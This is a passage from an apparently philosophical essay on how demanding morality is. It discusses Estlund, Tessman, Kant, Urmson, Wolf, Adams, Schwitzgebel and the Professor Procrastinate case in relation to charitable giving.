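Estlund's definition of ability implies that a woman with a severe phobia of blood is able to bandage a wound, because she would succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Yet it seems wrong to insist that she is able to do it. Estlund sets phobias, addictions and compulsions aside, and allows that some may cancel duties. But he needs to say why a phobia might cancel a duty when selfishness can't. The natural answer is that selfishness is a moral fault and a phobia isn't. This is plausible, and it fits his view that we can judge people for what they cannot bring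 themselves to do, but it means his definition of ability doesn't settle the matter by itself. Nicholas Southwood thinks that Estlund's argument fails, but that it suggests a different way to defend the same conclusion.

People who have a duty may still have an excuse for not carrying it out. Estlund imagines someone who could save several lives by crossing a glass bridge thousands of feet above a canyon, but is too frightened to step onto it. He thinks fear may excuse her, though she still ought to cross. Fear would not excuse her if she could make herself cross to save a cat, or people of her own race. A doctor who can't bring himself to work four more hours a week to help a dozen more patients, but would do it for slightly more pay, looks more like Bill than like the woman at the bridge.

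Estlund therefore gives Singer a good answer to critics who say his standard is false because people are too selfish to meet it, though this answer doesn't show that the standard is true. Estlund accepts that some supposed duties may be unreasonably demanding, but he thinks this depends on whether people are justified in favouring their own families and projects, not on how strongly they are inclined to.

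### Duties that nobody could carry out

Tessman rejects the principle that ought implies can. In *The Questions of Plural and Conflicting Demands* (Tessman, 2016), she writes that morality is sometimes "not just extremely demanding, it's impossibly demanding". In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS officer makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tells her both will die if she refuses. On Tessman's view, the mother has a duty to protect each child and still has both duties even though she can't fulfil both, so even the best thing she can do is a moral failure.

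Tessman thinks some duties lapse when they conflict with others. If a man breaks a lunch date to take a neighbour to hospital, he can make it up to his friend, and his duty to turn up for lunch lapses. But a duty is "non-negotiable" when nothing could replace or compensate for what someone loses. Tessman thinks we recognize these duties by intuition, and that some kinds of love depend on them. A loving parent finds it unthinkable not to protect her child, so she feels she must do it even when she can't. If she told herself she had no duty because the rescue was impossible, she would be treating not protecting her child as one of her options.

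The philosopher Eva Kittay objected that there are good reasons to keep the principle, including that it spares people the pain of seeing themselves as failures. Tessman agrees that we should not blame people for failing to do the impossible in the way we blame them for failing to do what they could have done. But if the mother is not to blame, it is hard to distinguish her failure from a terrible loss. She could feel the same anguish while believing only that she would have given anything to save both children. Bernard Williams suggested another way to describe such conflicts. On his description, she ought to save each child, but it is not true that she ought to save both. She can then fulfill either duty, though not both.

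Nadia can't use this disagreement to excuse herself, whoever is right. Tessman says that most well-off people do far too little of what morality requires, and that reading philosophers on these demands led her to give away more money. She told the Blog of the APA (*the impossible demands of morality*, 2017) that her view makes moral life extremely difficult but does not imply that people must do an extreme amount.

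### Kant's endless progress

Kant held both that people can do whatever they ought to do and that morality demands a will that fits the moral law completely, which no human being has at any moment of their life. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he reconciled these claims by appealing to life after death. Since morality requires this perfection, he concluded that we must be able to approach it through endless progress. That would take endless time, so he thought we have to assume the soul is immortal. In Kant's view, God, who is outside time, can see the whole of this progress at once and accept it as complete.

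Someone who always gets better might fall short of perfection at every moment, while their progress as a whole amounts to perfection. Similarly, if we add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, we never reach 1 in any finite number of steps, but the infinite series adds up to exactly 1. Endless progress does not guarantee perfection, however. If we start with a quarter and then add an eighth, a sixteenth and so on, the total also grows for ever but never gets past a half.

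In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant holds that we have a duty to strive for perfection but not to reach it in this life. People who don't believe in an afterlife can still use this idea. Anyone can fulfil the duty by continuing to improve, however badly they start. This approach suits traits such as patience better than it suits famine relief. If Nadia gives 1 per cent of her income this year and 2 per cent next year, she is improving, but the people she could have saved by giving more this year will be dead.

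### Saints and heroes

Many people would say that Nadia would be admirable if she gave away £10,000 a year, but that she does nothing wrong by keeping it. Philosophers call gifts like this *supererogatory*, meaning that they are good to give but not wrong to withhold. In *Saints and Heroes* (1958), J. O. Urmson complained that moral philosophers usually divided actions into duties, wrong actions and merely permissible actions. None of these describes what a soldier does when he throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. No officer could have ordered him to do it, and nobody would have blamed him if he hadn't.

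Singer discusses Urmson's view that we draw this line because rules of duty forbid behaviour that would make living together intolerable. Urmson and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick also thought that a basic moral code should not be too far beyond the capacities of ordinary people, because otherwise they would stop following it altogether. If we tell people that they must neither commit murder nor keep money they don't need, they may ignore both rules.

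Singer replies that this explains the line without justifying it, because a society can function well while foreigners starve. He doubts that asking people to give more would lead them to murder, and thinks that what seems realistic depends heavily on what other people do. Suggesting that a rich man give away half his income will sound absurd where giving 5 per cent counts as very generous. Singer's best point is that Urmson and Sidgwick's argument concerns only what we should demand of others. Nadia may be wise not to lecture her colleagues about their holidays even if she shouldn't take one herself.

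Urmson's example also differs greatly from hers, because the soldier gives up his life and she would be giving up clothes and restaurants. Urmson shows that some good acts go beyond duty, which is a problem for anyone who thinks we must always do the most good we can. But he does not show that ordinary generosity goes beyond duty.

*Moral Saints* (Wolf, 1982) argues that moral perfection is not even an attractive ideal. Wolf defines a moral saint as someone "whose every action is as morally good as possible", and describes two kinds. The Loving Saint is happy when he makes other people happy. The Rational Saint wants the same things as the rest of us but gives them up out of duty. Both spend all their time on work such as feeding the hungry and raising money for Oxfam, so neither has time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. The Loving Saint gives up pleasures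 such as fishing trips so easily that Wolf suspects he never really loved them. She also suspects that the Rational Saint may hate himself or be terrified of damnation.

Wolf argues that saints lack some good qualities that we are right to admire, such as Groucho Marx's wit or a great chef's skill, and concludes that it is good *not* to be a moral saint. This is her answer to the suggestion that we dislike saints because they make us feel guilty.

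Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that real saints are nothing like the ones Wolf describes. St Francis was eccentric and joyful, and Gandhi offended people by being very truthful instead of very nice. Adams thinks Wolf wrongly assumes that the best person must make every action as good as possible. Albert Schweitzer, who ran a hospital in Africa, kept a piano there and played it before he realized that this would help him raise money. He could probably have spent that time on something morally better, but nobody thinks less of him for it. According to Adams, saints are free to do such things because they trust in a divine goodness that is enough for every need, so they do not feel that everything depends on them.

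Adams is convincing about what saints are like. But Singer could ask whether Schweitzer should have been with a patient instead of at the piano, and people who don't share Schweitzer's faith can't answer that God will provide. Similarly, an oboist who hears a child drowning outside her window can't refuse to help on Wolf's ground that a life without music would be barren. Wolf can reply that a lifetime of such interruptions would make a life barren, even though one would not. This is a reason to think that people may keep *some* time and money for themselves, and Adams quotes Wolf as saying that any plausible moral theory needs a place for supererogation. But neither point shows that they may keep as much as most people do.

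### Aiming for the middle

In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel (2018) agrees with Wolf that morality is very demanding, and that it is often reasonable to act immorally when morality conflicts with other things we care about deeply. But he thinks most people use the saints as an excuse for not being better. They could be kinder, more reliable and more generous without ruining their lives, but prefer not to be. In his view, most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, rather than good by any fixed standard.

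One study Schwitzgebel cites took place at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were stealing about a ton of fossilized wood a month. Robert Cialdini and colleagues put different signs on the paths. When a sign asked people not to take wood and showed a thief crossed out in red, 1.7 per cent of visitors stole some, compared with 8 per cent when the sign said that many past visitors had taken wood. Schwitzgebel admits that the other 92 per cent may have been following a fixed rule against stealing. Some who took wood may also have concluded from the sign that taking it wasn't very wrong. Schwitzgebel also relies on studies of moral licensing, but that evidence has become much weaker since he wrote.

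Schwitzgebel's thesis would explain why ethics professors condemn eating meat more often than their colleagues do but seem to eat about as much of it. He imagines Max, who tells his class that he is convinced eating meat is wrong, answers every objection, and then goes to the cafeteria for a cheeseburger. If Max aims only to be as good as his friends and colleagues, his conclusion about meat gives him no reason to change. He now thinks less of everyone's behaviour, including his own, but he is still no worse than they are.

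Schwitzgebel says we can find out what people are aiming for by looking at when they try harder and when they relax. This is his answer to the objection that most people believe they are morally better than average, so they must be aiming higher than the middle. A well-known ethicist once told Schwitzgebel that he was aiming for a B+. Schwitzgebel compares this to a student who says she wants a B+ but does no more work after getting a C+, which shows she was only hoping for a B+.

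But the student knows she got a C+. If she had sincerely mistaken it for a B+, we couldn't tell from her lack of effort that she was aiming low. People who overrate their own goodness may be in the same position. Schwitzgebel replies that we should judge people's aims by objective moral standards, because their own standards tend to flatter them. This makes his thesis easier to defend but weaker, because people could then "aim" for mediocrity while sincerely trying to be good and misjudging how well they are doing.

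Schwitzgebel thinks aiming to be morally average is somewhat bad but not terrible, and he answers several excuses for it. Some people say it is unfair to expect more of them than of everyone else. He replies that an insurance official who rejects a sick person's claim on a flimsy pretext does wrong even if all her colleagues would do the same. Others excuse their bad deeds by pointing to their good ones, but few would say out loud that they may insult a cashier because they are cleaning up a river that afternoon.

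He calls another excuse the Happy Coincidence Defence. For example, he often travels to give talks, and could tell himself that this makes him a better father, teacher and citizen of the world. That might be true, but it is suspiciously convenient. He also admits that the money he spent on a family trip to Paris could probably have saved a few lives.

Finally, people may say that they are already doing the best they can, and that trying harder would only make things worse. Schwitzgebel is ready to believe this of a homeless mother of three who has coped with a cold winter and physical abuse, but not of most people.

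These are good answers, but they don't show that mediocrity is only somewhat bad. Schwitzgebel sets aside the view that comfortable people are horrible for living in luxury while others are poor. If Singer is right about what comfortable people owe, they may be worse than mediocre.

### Professor Procrastinate

Some people who decide to do much better know from experience that they won't keep it up. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) discusses a case of this kind, a version of one Holly Smith described in 1978. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has plenty of time. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. If he declines, someone else will write a slightly worse one. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and nobody will review the book, which is the worst outcome. Nothing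 would prevent him from writing the review after accepting, but he wouldn't do it.

*Possibilists* say that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. *Actualists* say that he ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted. The actualists' advice seems sensible, especially when the stakes are high. In Smith's version, the professor must decide whether to comment on a student's paper before a job talk, and the student will get no job if the professor agrees and then does nothing.

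Actualism lets people escape duties through their own faults. A conscientious professor would have to accept, while Procrastinate may decline because he is lazy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a much worse case. A murderer could easily kill nobody, but if he doesn't kill one person today, he will choose to kill ten tomorrow. Actualists have to say he ought to kill someone today.

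Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, reply that Procrastinate has two duties. He ought to decline, and he also ought to accept *and write the review*. He can't do both, but he can still avoid doing anything wrong. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation. Procrastinate ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review. If he accepted and wrote it, he would have had no duty to decline. So his laziness doesn't excuse him from writing the review. Estlund agrees that any duty to decline would arise only because Procrastinate was going to violate his duty to accept and write.

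Possibilists can similarly say that Procrastinate ought to accept, but that *if* he isn't going to write the review, he ought to decline. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen distinguish two senses of "ought", one of which takes a person's shortcomings into account. All these philosophers can agree that a friend who knows Procrastinate well should tell him to decline.

Possibilism can also be too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Apathetic Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer. If he plays video games tonight instead, he will spend the money on more games. Possibilists still have to say that he may play, because he could play tonight and give the money tomorrow, which would be just as good as reading and then giving.

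Nadia may be in Procrastinate's position. Suppose that if she promises to give £10,000 a year, she will resent it, cancel after three months having given £2,500, and never give again. If she promises £3,000 a year, she will keep it up for twenty years and give £60,000. She should promise £3,000 a year, but this does not show that she owes only that much, because she could have promised £10,000 and kept her promise. If she gave up only because she missed restaurants, she would be like Bill, but if she gave up because she was worn out, she might have an excuse.

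She can also make the failure she predicts less likely. She could ask her bank to send the money on payday, before she can spend it, or agree with a friend that they will both give a little more each year. If she expects to weaken and could easily take such precautions, she can't excuse herself by saying she knew she would fail.
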